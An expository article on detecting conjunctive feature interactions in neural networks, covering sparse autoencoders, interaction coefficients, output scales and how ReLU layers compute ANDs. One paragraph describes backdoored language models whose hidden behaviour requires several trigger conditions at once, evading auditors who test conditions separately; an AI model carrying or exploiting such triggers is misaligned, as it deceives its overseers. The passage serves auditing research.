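# Detecting conjunctive feature interactions in neural network representations

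## Features, latents and conjunctions

A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called an activation vector or activation, to the next. A language model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), produces one activation for every token at every layer. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from these numbers, and much of it describes an activation as a mixture of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Some features become active, or have an effect, only when two or more other features are present together. Such a feature or effect is called a conjunction.

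### Features as directions

The obvious place to look for a feature is a single neuron, that is, one entry in the activation vector. This often disappoints. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small language model with 512 neurons in its one MLP block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). One of those neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They therefore modelled a feature as a direction, a fixed pattern across all the neurons, which can be present in a larger or smaller amount. An activation x is then roughly a constant plus a weighted sum of directions:

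x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its strength on the current input, and b is a constant bias vector. The case against using neurons as the units of description is weaker than it looked in 2023. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as the learned directions meant to replace them. A direction can coincide with a neuron, so the weighted sum covers both neurons and learned directions.

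A layer may represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Some feature directions must then overlap, because a space with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. Overlap causes interference, in which a readout along one direction also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active on the same input. Superposition works tolerably well as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

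A representation can have a low average error and still lose the feature combinations that a search for conjunctions is meant to find. In an example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), two on/off features are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that interprets a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second is right whenever at most one of them is on. When both are on, h is zero, exactly as when neither is, so the decoder misses the conjunction. If each feature is on independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², so the average error is tiny for rare features. Three features stored at 120-degree angles in a plane behave similarly. The decoder recovers each one perfectly when it is active alone, but all three at equal strength sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that state from one with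 no active features.

### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

Nobody has a list of a trained network's features, so researchers estimate them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small model that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder subtracts a bias from the activation, multiplies the result by a learned matrix, adds a second bias and sets every negative number to zero. In symbols,

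z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),

where ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, a unit of the dictionary. The biases and the cut-off at zero together act as a threshold, and a latent stays silent until its input exceeds it. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises latent activity, so only a few latents are active at once. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from 512 neurons.

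The decoder is additive, with no term for pairs of latents. Each active latent contributes its own direction in proportion to its strength, regardless of which other latents are active. However, if training has given a combination of two features its own dictionary entry, a single latent may fire only when both features are present.

Latents do not always correspond to the network's features, although *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) says they are commonly read that way. Shi and colleagues report that an SAE may split one feature into several latents. They also cite SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values but which still scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Labels can also mislead. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), one latent's label implied that it should fire on the word "coffee" by itself, but it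 appeared to need the right context as well. Another latent, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was largely unaffected by context. The labels did not reveal this difference, so a latent labelled as one concept may respond to a combination.

Activations alone do not show whether the network uses a feature. To test this, researchers ablate the feature by removing its contribution and observe what changes. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) subtract zᵢdᵢ from the activation and leave everything else in place, including the SAE's reconstruction error. They then run the remaining layers on the edited activation and compare the new output with the original. Removing several latents means subtracting the corresponding term for each.

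These subtractions add up at the edited layer, but their effects on the output may not, because later layers contain nonlinear steps in which one contribution can amplify or cancel another. We therefore can't infer joint effects from the fact that the decoder is additive. Ma and colleagues prove that the effects of separate removals would add exactly if the rest of the computation were affine (a linear map plus a constant) over the states tested.

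### Three meanings of "star and coffee"

Suppose a language model has one feature for "star" and another for "coffee", and some unit inside it fires for "Starbucks". *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to motivate an autoencoder with terms for combinations of latents. The claim that "star" and "coffee" go together in this model could mean any of three things, and each needs separate evidence.

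The weakest form of conjunction is co-occurrence, where two features are active on the same input but nothing has to depend on their being active together. A five-star review of a café would be an example. Koromilas and colleagues, whose SAEs keep the 64 strongest of 16,384 latents at each token, measure co-occurrence by counting the token positions where both latents are among the 64. A count well above what the two separate frequencies predict shows that the features are associated, but the cause may be something else, such as a topic that brings up both. Pérez-Reche (2026) notes more generally, in the review *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, that a shared environment or an unobserved variable can produce joint dependence among elements that never interact directly.

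A stronger claim is that the network has a separate internal feature for the pair. Evidence for this must include activations on inputs with "star" alone, "coffee" alone, both, and neither. The candidate unit should be active only when both are present. If the two features never occur apart in the data, this test is impossible, because a unit that detects the pair and a unit that detects only "coffee" would fire on the same inputs.

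Even a clean result does not show how the unit gets its value. The network might recognise the name "Starbucks" from its spelling, without using the "star" or "coffee" features. To show that the unit is built from these features, one has to ablate each of them at an earlier layer and check that the unit stops activating.

The third claim is that the two features change a later output only when both are present. For example, "star" would raise the probability that the model assigns to "Seattle", the company's home city, as the next word only if "coffee" is also present, and vice versa. Testing this requires intervening on the two features and measuring the output in all four states (both present, either one alone, neither), because recorded activations cannot establish whether the effect of one feature depends on the state of the other.

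An internal pair feature and a joint effect on the output can each exist without the other. The network may compute a "Starbucks" feature that no later layer uses for the output in question, or the layer under study may hold only "star" and "coffee" features, which a later layer combines. *LLM Forensics* (2026) illustrates the gap between detection and effect using language models with a planted trigger that makes them switch language. In one of them, Gaperon-8B, individual latents often separated triggered text from control text almost perfectly, but how well a latent separated the two was, on its own, a poor guide to whether it had a causal role.

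Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the general rule behind these distinctions in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Observation supports claims of association, while ablation and similar edits support claims about the effects of those edits on the prompts tested. Neither shows that a particular set of components is the only mechanism for a behaviour. By this standard, a trained SAE supports only limited claims on its own, because it provides a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the training activations well, and other sets might do so equally well.

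### Order, and the cost of a missed conjunction

An interaction is the part of a joint effect left over after subtracting the effects of smaller sets of features, and its order is the number of features involved. The interaction between "star" and "coffee" has order two. If the "Starbucks" unit also required a feature for company names, and so ignored the café review, the order would be three.

In most of the literature, "higher-order" means involving three or more elements. Pérez-Reche defines a higher-order interaction as a coupling of at least three elements that no sum of pairwise contributions can reproduce. That threshold suits fields where the standard model is a pairwise network. In interpretability, the standard description is a list of single features, each with its own effect, which can't capture an interaction between even two features. The search for conjunctions therefore starts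 at two. The order of an interaction also depends on which elements are counted. For systems that change over time, Pérez-Reche includes the affected element, so the joint influence of two elements on a third has order three, whereas counting only the inputs would give two.

A description that lists features one at a time will mispredict their joint effect when they interact strongly. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about activation patching, a method related to ablation that replaces a component's activation with its value on a different input. The scores of individual components may not predict the effect of patching them together.

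Conjunctions matter for safety because a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions chosen by whoever planted it, may require several conditions at once. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model whose answers favour redistribution only when a prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. Their training data for such backdoors included prompts that nearly matched the trigger, to which the model was meant to respond normally. An auditor who tested the affiliation and the policy question separately would see nothing unusual, and adding the two results would wrongly predict normal behaviour for the pair. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes attacks that scatter several trigger keys across different parts of a prompt, so that any incomplete set looks harmless.

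Interactions do not necessarily dominate ordinary behaviour. When Ma and colleagues removed random subsets of the 16 most active latents, the latents' individual effects explained most of the variation in output in many settings. The median unexplained share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, and was about 2 per cent for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B. However, the tasks were familiar ones, such as copying and recalling facts, and the results would not reflect a rare but serious conjunction that none of the test prompts triggered.

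Finding conjunctions is difficult for four reasons. First, there is no agreed definition of an interaction, and whether an effect counts as one can depend on the state from which the experimenter adds or removes features. Second, conjunctions are rare in data. If two independent features are each active on one token in a thousand, they are active together on one in a million. Third, the number of possible combinations is very large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that a set of SAEs covering the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small model by current standards, has 425,984 latents. These form about 91 billion pairs, and far more triples. Fourth, testing so many combinations produces many false positives. The 10,000 most active latents of a single dictionary form about 50 million pairs, and a test with a 5 per cent false positive rate would flag about 2.5 million of them even if no two latents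 interacted.

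## Definitions of an interaction, tested on AND, OR and XOR

Several definitions of an interaction are in use, and they can give different results for the same function. The differences are easiest to see on functions small enough to write out in full, such as AND, OR and XOR of two features that are each either on (1) or off (0). AND is 1 only when both features are on, OR is 1 when at least one is on, and XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one is on. Below, v(S) is the output when the features in the set S are on and all others are off. The output might be the activation of an internal unit, or the score a language model gives to a possible next token. For the features "star" and "coffee", the four values are v(neither), v(star), v(coffee) and v(both).

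### Non-additivity and the subset property

The broadest definition comes from statistics. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, and Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, a paper that also gives an algorithm for finding interactions, define it by what a function is not. A set I of variables interacts in a function f unless f is a sum of parts that each omit one member of the set:

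f(x) = Σ fᵢ(all variables except xᵢ), with one part for each i in I.

The parts can be arbitrarily nonlinear and can use variables outside the set. In an example from Sorokina and colleagues, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃, every pair of variables interacts, but there is no three-way interaction because each term omits one variable. In an example used by Tsang and colleagues, x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), the sine term creates a three-way interaction between x₂, x₃ and x₄ because no sum of two-variable functions can reproduce it.

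For two on/off features the definition comes down to one number,

v(both) − v(star) − v(coffee) + v(neither),

which is zero exactly when the two effects add. It equals 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR, so all three functions contain an interaction, and a test for non-additivity alone cannot pick out the conjunction. A positive value does not settle the matter either. If the output is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one and 3 with both, the number is again 1, although each feature has an effect by itself.

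Under this definition, a d-way interaction can exist only if all its (d−1)-way subsets also interact, a result Sorokina and colleagues credit to earlier work by Giles Hooker. For example, if we add a third feature for company names, and "star" and "coffee" do not interact, then the function is the sum of a part that omits "star" and a part that omits "coffee". Each part omits at least one of the three features, so the three cannot interact either. Once all the interacting pairs are known, the only triples left to test are those whose three pairs all interact.

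Whether this shortcut works depends on how the pairs were tested. In a three-way AND, "star" and "coffee" interact only while the company feature is on. With that feature off, the output is zero regardless of the other two. In a three-way XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of features are on, the four-term number for "star" and "coffee" is −2 with the third feature off and +2 with it on, so it averages to zero if the third feature is on half the time. A search that measures each pair in one fixed context, or averages over contexts, can therefore discard a pair that interacts and miss the triple.

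### Three sets of coefficients

Non-additivity is a yes-or-no property. To measure the size of interactions, researchers write the function as a weighted sum of ANDs, ORs or parities and treat the weights as the interactions.

With ANDs, the weights are the Möbius coefficients. The coefficient of a set S is whatever remains of v(S) after subtracting the coefficients of all its smaller subsets, including the empty one. Written out,

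a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of features in S. For a pair this gives the four-term number above, as *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) sets out. For a triple it has eight terms:

a(123) = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(none).

Adding the coefficients of S and all its subsets gives back v(S). Game theorists call each coefficient a Harsanyi dividend. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) applies these coefficients to the words of a network's input. In "sit down and take it easy", "take", "it" and "easy" together contribute the meaning "calm down", and masking any one of them removes the effect. Li and Zhang rely on an earlier proof that no other set of AND effects reproduces the network's output on every masked version of the input.

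Their example for OR is a film review containing "boring and disappointing", where either word is enough to make the review negative. The OR coefficient of a non-empty set is

o(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(N∖T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where N is the set of all features and N∖T is that set without T. For the empty set, o is simply the output with every feature off. The Möbius formula starts from nothing and adds features, whereas this one starts from everything and removes them. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, accordingly treat an OR as an AND with the on and off states exchanged.

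The third kind of building block is a parity, which is +1 when an even number of the features in S are on and −1 when an odd number are. Its weight is the Fourier coefficient, the average over all 2ⁿ states of the output multiplied by the parity:

F(S) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| v(T), summed over all subsets T of N.

Here n is the total number of features, and |S∩T| is the number of features in S that are on. The example functions have the following coefficients.

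| Function | Building blocks | Constant | Each single feature | Each pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two | AND (Möbius) | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| | OR | 0 | 1 | −1 | |
| | Parity (Fourier) | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | |
| OR of two | AND (Möbius) | 0 | 1 | −1 | |
| | OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| | Parity (Fourier) | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | |
| XOR of two | AND (Möbius) | 0 | 1 | −2 | |
| | OR | 0 | −1 | 2 | |
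| | Parity (Fourier) | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | |
| AND of three | AND (Möbius) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | OR | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| | Parity (Fourier) | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | −1/8 |

Each function is a single term in the basis that suits it (XOR also needs a constant) and several terms in the others. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* that an AND of d features has one Möbius coefficient but 2^d non-zero Fourier coefficients. A ten-way AND therefore has 1,024 non-zero Fourier coefficients. An XOR of d features has one Fourier coefficient besides the constant but 2^d − 1 non-zero Möbius coefficients, which double in size and change sign with each order (1, −2, 4 and so on). So "the order of an interaction" means little unless one names the basis. For example, a three-way AND has pairwise terms in the Fourier basis but none in the Möbius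 basis.

The coefficients of the full set of features are either zero in all three bases or non-zero in all three. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) gives the conversion formula a(N) = (−2)ⁿF(N) for the full set, and the set's OR coefficient equals a(N) up to sign. A smaller set interacts, in the sense of non-additivity, exactly when some non-zero term contains the whole set, whichever basis is used. For example, "star" and "coffee" interact in the three-way AND even though their own Möbius coefficient is zero, because the triple's non-zero term contains them both.

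Explanations that mix ANDs and ORs bring a further ambiguity. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a toy function:

(x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) + (x₂ AND x₃) + (x₃ AND x₄) + (x₄ OR x₅).

As written, the function has three AND terms and one OR term. But x₄ OR x₅ equals x₄ + x₅ − (x₄ AND x₅), so replacing the OR term with these three terms gives a description with six AND terms. The two descriptions give identical outputs in all 32 states, so no experiment on the outputs can distinguish them. A common remedy is to prefer the description whose coefficients have the smallest total size, because a network is expected to have few strong interactions. Chen and colleagues tried this on BERT, a language model that classified film-review sentences as positive or negative, but the results were unstable. Two runs from different starting values produced sets of strongest interactions that overlapped by only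 21 per cent.

The Möbius basis is the natural choice for a claim that something happens only when several features are present, because it turns the claim into a single number, but it amplifies noise. A Möbius coefficient of order d adds and subtracts 2^d measurements, so if each has an independent error of typical size σ, the coefficient's error is 2^(d/2)σ, which is 2σ for a pair and about 5.7σ for five features. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) chose the Fourier basis for *SPEX*, a method that explains language-model outputs by masking parts of the input, because an earlier algorithm built on the Möbius basis failed in practice when noise was amplified. Parities are orthogonal, meaning that they are uncorrelated over the full set of states, whereas ANDs are not, because "star AND coffee" can be on only when "star" is on. Estimating Fourier coefficients first and then converting them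 does not fully avoid the problem, because the conversion multiplies their errors by two for every feature in the set.

### How much of a conjunction looks additive

The AND of two features is 1 only when both are on, but it has non-zero Fourier coefficients for each single feature because those coefficients reflect averages. If "coffee" is on half the time, switching "star" on raises the average output of the AND from 0 to 1/2. This is a main effect, even though "star" has no effect when "coffee" is off. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) defines a pure interaction as the variance in the outcome that no smaller set of variables can explain. The functional ANOVA is the decomposition that assigns as much variance as possible to single variables first, then to pairs, and so on. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020)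 points out that, by this standard, a product X₁X₂ is a pure interaction only if the two variables are uncorrelated and have mean zero. An on/off feature that is ever on has a mean above zero, so an AND of independent features always includes main effects.

One can work out the split by hand for independent features that are each on with probability p. Write each feature as xᵢ = p + uᵢ, where uᵢ has mean zero and variance p(1−p). Then

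x₁x₂ = p² + pu₁ + pu₂ + u₁u₂.

The last three terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The two main effects together contribute 2p³(1−p) and the interaction contributes p²(1−p)², for a total of p²(1−p²). The interaction's share of the variance is therefore (1−p)/(1+p), which is a third at p = 1/2 and about 98 per cent at p = 0.01.

The same expansion for three features has three single terms, three pairwise terms and one three-way term. At p = 1/2, each of the seven has variance 1/64, the square of its Fourier coefficient in the table. Single features account for 3/7 of the variance, pairs for 3/7 and the triple for 1/7, so a model with no three-way term can explain 6/7, or 86 per cent, of the variance of a pure three-way AND. The best such model predicts 7/8 when all three features are on and either 1/8 or −1/8 in the other seven states, so it is off by 1/8 in every state. A good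 fit from a pairwise model is therefore weak evidence against a three-way conjunction.

The shares change greatly with p:

| Probability that each feature is on | Two-way AND: interaction | Three-way AND: single features | Three-way AND: pairs | Three-way AND: triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.03% | 2.9% | 97.0% |
| 0.1 | 81.8% | 2.7% | 24.3% | 73.0% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
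| 0.9 | 5.3% | 89.7% | 10.0% | 0.4% |

The top row resembles natural text, where most features are rare. Nearly all the variance of the AND is interaction, but the total variance is very small because rare features seldom occur together. The bottom row resembles an experiment that starts with all the features present and removes each one a tenth of the time. Under those conditions, the same function looks almost additive. Ma and colleagues' finding that individual latents explained most of the effect of removing random subsets therefore depends on how they chose the subsets as well as on the network. Even a single two-way AND would look two-thirds additive if each latent were kept half the time.

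Geneticists face the same problem with epistasis, their term for interactions between genes. *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* separates functional epistasis, the underlying biochemical mechanism, from statistical epistasis, a deviation from additivity whose size depends on how common the gene variants are in the population. Lengerich and colleagues conclude more generally that one can interpret an effect only together with a data distribution. In the extreme case where two correlated features, such as "star" and "coffee", always occur together, no variance is left for an interaction to explain.

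Features and latents also vary in strength, which shifts even more of the variance to low-order terms. Grabisch and Labreuche prove that when independent features vary uniformly between 0 and 1, and the output extends the on/off function as a sum of products, the variance of each term is its squared Fourier coefficient divided by 3 once for each feature in the term. For a product of three features, the three-way term then has 1/37 of the variance, compared with 1/7 for the on/off version at p = 1/2.

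Nor does the interaction term by itself identify a conjunction. Let X be +1 when exactly one of two features is on and −1 otherwise. Lengerich and colleagues rewrite the two functions as

x₁ AND x₂ = 1/4 + ½(x₁ − ½) + ½(x₂ − ½) − ¼X

x₁ OR x₂ = 3/4 + ½(x₁ − ½) + ½(x₂ − ½) + ¼X.

AND and OR have identical main effects, and their interactions are the same XOR pattern with opposite signs. In practice, even the sign may be uninformative, because a feature that lowers the output reverses it. Identifying an AND therefore requires the outputs for all four input combinations.

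### The scale of the output

For a language model, v can be a probability p, its logarithm log p, or its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). This choice can create an interaction, remove it or reverse its sign. Chen and colleagues suggest log-odds for classifiers, while Kang and colleagues use the raw score of the positive class for sentiment and a measure based on log-probability for generated text.

Suppose a model gives "Seattle" a 1 per cent probability of being the next token, and the features "star" and "coffee" each multiply the odds by ten. The odds are 1 to 99 with neither feature, 10 to 99 with only one, and 100 to 99 with both.

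| Scale | Neither | "Star" only | "Coffee" only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.0% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 50.3% | +33 points |
| Log-odds | −4.60 | −2.29 | −2.29 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Log-probability | −4.61 | −2.39 | −2.39 | −0.69 | −0.52 |

The same four outputs show a large positive interaction in probability, none in log-odds and a negative one in log-probability. The sign of an interaction can also depend on the scale in real data. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) discuss a study in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11 per cent for people exposed to neither tobacco nor asbestos, 0.67 per cent with asbestos only, 0.95 per cent with smoking only and 4.5 per cent with both. The joint risk is about 3 percentage points higher than it would be if the separate effects added. But it is 41 times the baseline, which is less than the factor of more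 than 52 that comes from multiplying the separate risk ratios, 8.6 and 6.1. VanderWeele and Knol also note that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of these scales. Readers who are told that two factors interact, but not on which scale, therefore learn little more than that both factors matter.

The claim that a feature fires "only when both" others are present is stronger and therefore less dependent on scale. It requires v(star), v(coffee) and v(neither) to be equal and v(both) to be different. Converting probabilities to log-odds, or applying any other strictly increasing transformation, preserves whether values are equal, so an exact conjunction remains one on every such scale. VanderWeele and Knol make a similar point about what they call a pure interaction, in which an exposure affects one group and has no effect in another. The "Seattle" example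 fails the requirement on all three scales because "star" alone raises the probability ninefold.

Measured values are never exactly equal, however, so the scale matters again. Suppose the log-odds are −9 with neither feature and each feature adds 4. The probabilities are then about 0.01 per cent with neither, 0.7 per cent with either one and 27 per cent with both. These probabilities look like a conjunction, although the two effects are additive in log-odds. Probabilities near zero or one compress the effects of single features, so log-odds are the better scale for checking that each feature does nothing alone. Log-odds can also exaggerate small changes, since a rise from one in a billion to one in ten million is large in log-odds but irrelevant to behaviour. An auditor who wants to know how often a model will produce a harmful output needs the difference in probability. VanderWeele and Knol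 similarly recommend risk differences for public health decisions because these reflect the number of cases. Their advice to report both scales, and preferably the underlying risks, also applies here, because readers can calculate whichever interaction they need from a table of the four outputs.

Averages over prompts can hide interactions on individual prompts. If the percentages in the "Seattle" table were shares of prompts on which the model's top choice is "Seattle", their log-odds would still show no interaction. Yet "Seattle" would come first on 50.3 per cent of prompts with both features present, and at most 19.4 per cent of prompts (9.2 + 9.2 + 1.0) could also produce it in one of the other three states. At least 30.9 per cent of prompts would therefore produce it only when both features are present. This calculation applies a test that VanderWeele and Knol describe for finding individuals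 who develop an outcome if and only if they have both exposures. Epidemiologists have to infer such cases from group rates, because each person has only one history of exposure, but an experimenter can run the same prompt through a neural network in all four states and count these prompts directly.

For an internal unit, choosing a scale means choosing whether to measure the input before the threshold or the activation after it. Each feature can add the same fixed amount to the input, with no interaction, while the activation stays at zero until both features are present, so the claim that a unit fires only when both are present is about its activation.

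## How a network layer computes an AND of features

The threshold that lets a unit fire only on a pair is a standard part of a network. A neuron in an MLP block applies ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. With two on/off features a and b, weights of 1 and a bias of −1, it computes

ReLU(a + b − 1).

With only one feature on, the total is zero, so the neuron is active only when both are on. An AND of three features needs a bias of −2, and an AND of n features needs −(n − 1).

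| a | b | a + b − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

| How many of a, b and c are on | a + b + c − 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 |
| Any one | −1 | 0 |
| Any two | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Such a neuron is a threshold gate, which activates only when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a cut-off. OR and XOR take two neurons each. ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1) computes OR, and doubling the second term gives XOR. The AND gate works only if the features are close to 0 or 1, because a feature of strength 2 on its own gives the same output as two features of strength 1.

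### Every pair from one layer

Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons if each pair had its own neuron. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked how few neurons can compute all the pairwise ANDs, a task they called universal AND. The input has m on/off features, at most s of which are on at once. Each pair must have a readout, a fixed weighted sum of the neurons' activations, that stays within a small error ε of the pair's AND on every allowed input.

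This requirement is stricter than the usual test of a linear probe, a weighted sum that researchers fit to predict some property from activations. A probe often has to get only the right side of a cut-off. The sum a + b exceeds 1.5 only when both features are on, so a network that represents two features linearly makes their AND separable without computing it, as Marks (2024) notes in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*. But the sum is 1 rather than 0 when only one feature is on. Any weighted sum of a and b has an error of at least 1/4 in some state, because its four-term interaction is always zero, whereas that of AND is 1, so its errors in the four states must total at least 1. Any smaller ε requires a nonlinear step.

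Hänni and colleagues also chose the stricter test because features that a cut-off merely separates may be useless for further computation. Suppose one feature is on when x is positive and another is on when y is positive, where x and y are coordinates that can take any value between −1 and 1. Inputs with a feature on can then be arbitrarily close to inputs with it off, and no MLP layer of any width makes the AND separable.

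Their construction connects each neuron to each input with a small probability p. Every connection has a weight of 1 and every neuron has a bias of −1, so a neuron is active whenever at least two of its inputs are on. To read the AND of "star" and "coffee", one averages the activations of the neurons connected to both. With 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and p = 0.05, for example, each neuron has about 50 inputs and responds to roughly 1,200 pairs, and each pair has about 25 neurons in common.

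Read-out error comes from other features that are on at the same time. When "star" is on and "coffee" is off, the 25 shared neurons sit exactly at their thresholds, so any other active feature pushes any of them it connects to above threshold. When neither is on, a shared neuron responds only if two other active features connect to it, which is rarer. The average readouts in this example are as follows.

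| State of the pair | Correct value | Readout, 3 features on in total | Readout, 10 features on in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1 | 1.05 | 1.40 |
| One on | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Neither on | 0 | 0.007 | 0.10 |

The method therefore depends on sparsity. A smaller p reduces the error, but the number of shared neurons is p² times the width, so halving p while keeping 25 shared neurons requires a layer four times as wide. Higher orders are harder because p must rise to about 0.14 for a triple to share 25 neurons in the same layer. When two of the three features are on, each additional active feature then adds about 0.14 to the readout, compared with 0.05 for a pair with one feature on.

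### How wide the layer must be

The published bounds are for several different tasks. In the table, m is the number of input features, m′ is the number of outputs and ε is the permitted error. All widths omit constant factors, and those in the second, third and fifth rows also omit logarithmic factors.

| Task | Width | Result reviewed or proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Store m′ sparse features, without computing them | log m′ | Shi and colleagues |
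| All pairwise ANDs, each input feature on its own axis | 1/ε² | Hänni and colleagues |
| All pairwise ANDs, inputs in superposition | √m/ε² | Hänni and colleagues |
| Any specified list of m′ ANDs, at most two inputs on | between √(m′ log m′) and √m′ log m′ | Adler and Shavit |
| A deep circuit of width m with at most s features on in each layer | m^(2/3)s² | Hänni and colleagues |

The abstract of Hänni and colleagues' paper gives m^(2/3) for the third task, but the theorem gives √m. The larger figure applies to deep circuits, which need additional layers to correct errors that would otherwise build up. The omitted logarithms matter in practice. In the second row they amount to log⁸ m, which Shi and colleagues put at about 25 billion for a million features. Taken at face value with ε = 0.1, the formula requires more neurons than assigning one to each pair.

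The fourth row comes from *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024), which derives a lower bound from a counting argument. If a single architecture must be able to compute every ordering of a list of m′ ANDs, its parameters need about m′ log m′ bits to specify the ordering. A layer of width d has about d² weights, so d must be at least about √(m′ log m′) if depth and precision are fixed. For all pairs of m features, this bound is more than m. Shi and colleagues resolve the apparent conflict with the √m of Hänni and colleagues by pointing out that the list of all pairs is fixed, so the parameters don't have to encode an ordering. Neither bound gives the number of neurons a particular trained network needs for the few ANDs it uses.

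In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave each pair of features its own threshold unit and asked how wide the activation feeding those units must be. They stored m features along random directions, with k of them active. When log k is negligible compared with log m, a cut-off of 1.5 requires a width of about 16k log m for the expected number of errors to approach zero, but only 8k log m for all outputs to be right with high probability. The best cut-off reduces these widths to 4k log m and 2k log m. This cut-off is closer to 2 than to 1.5 because pairs with one active member far outnumber pairs with two. The two criteria require different widths because errors cluster, as one feature with unusually high interference can produce a false AND with many partners at once. False conjunctions may therefore look like a meaningful family built around one feature.

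Hänni and colleagues prove that even with random Gaussian weights and no bias, a sufficiently wide layer makes every pairwise AND of sparse features readable. For each pair, the readout adds the activations of neurons whose weights on the two features have the same sign and subtracts the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs. When only one feature is on, the two groups are equally active on average, so they cancel. When both are on, weights of the same sign reinforce each other, so the first group is more active and the difference is positive.

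### What trained networks do

Training may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on universal AND. The usual setup had 100 features, exactly three of them on in each input, 1,000 neurons, and a trained linear readout for the 4,950 pairs. Because most pairs have both features off in any input, Newgas weighted the loss so that the three groups of pairs, those with zero, one and two features on, counted equally.

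The resulting circuit was dense, with every neuron contributing to every output. Each neuron's input weights took just two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. With a bias of 0.05 and no other features on, their activations are:

| a | b | Both weights 0.1 | a: 0.1, b: −0.25 | a: −0.25, b: 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
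|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer classes, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying the result by four gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. Other combinations of the same four columns give XOR or any other function of the two features. No single class responds only when both features are present, so computing the AND requires combining classes.

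Newgas estimates, without a full proof, that the variance of the dense circuit's read-out error is proportional to s²/d, where d is the number of neurons. For the sparse construction it is roughly s/√d, so the dense circuit is more accurate when few features are on. Training produced dense circuits even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own. When about ten or more of the 100 features were active, training began to find poorer solutions, especially in layers with no more neurons than features. One was 0.4(a + b), which does not compute an AND.

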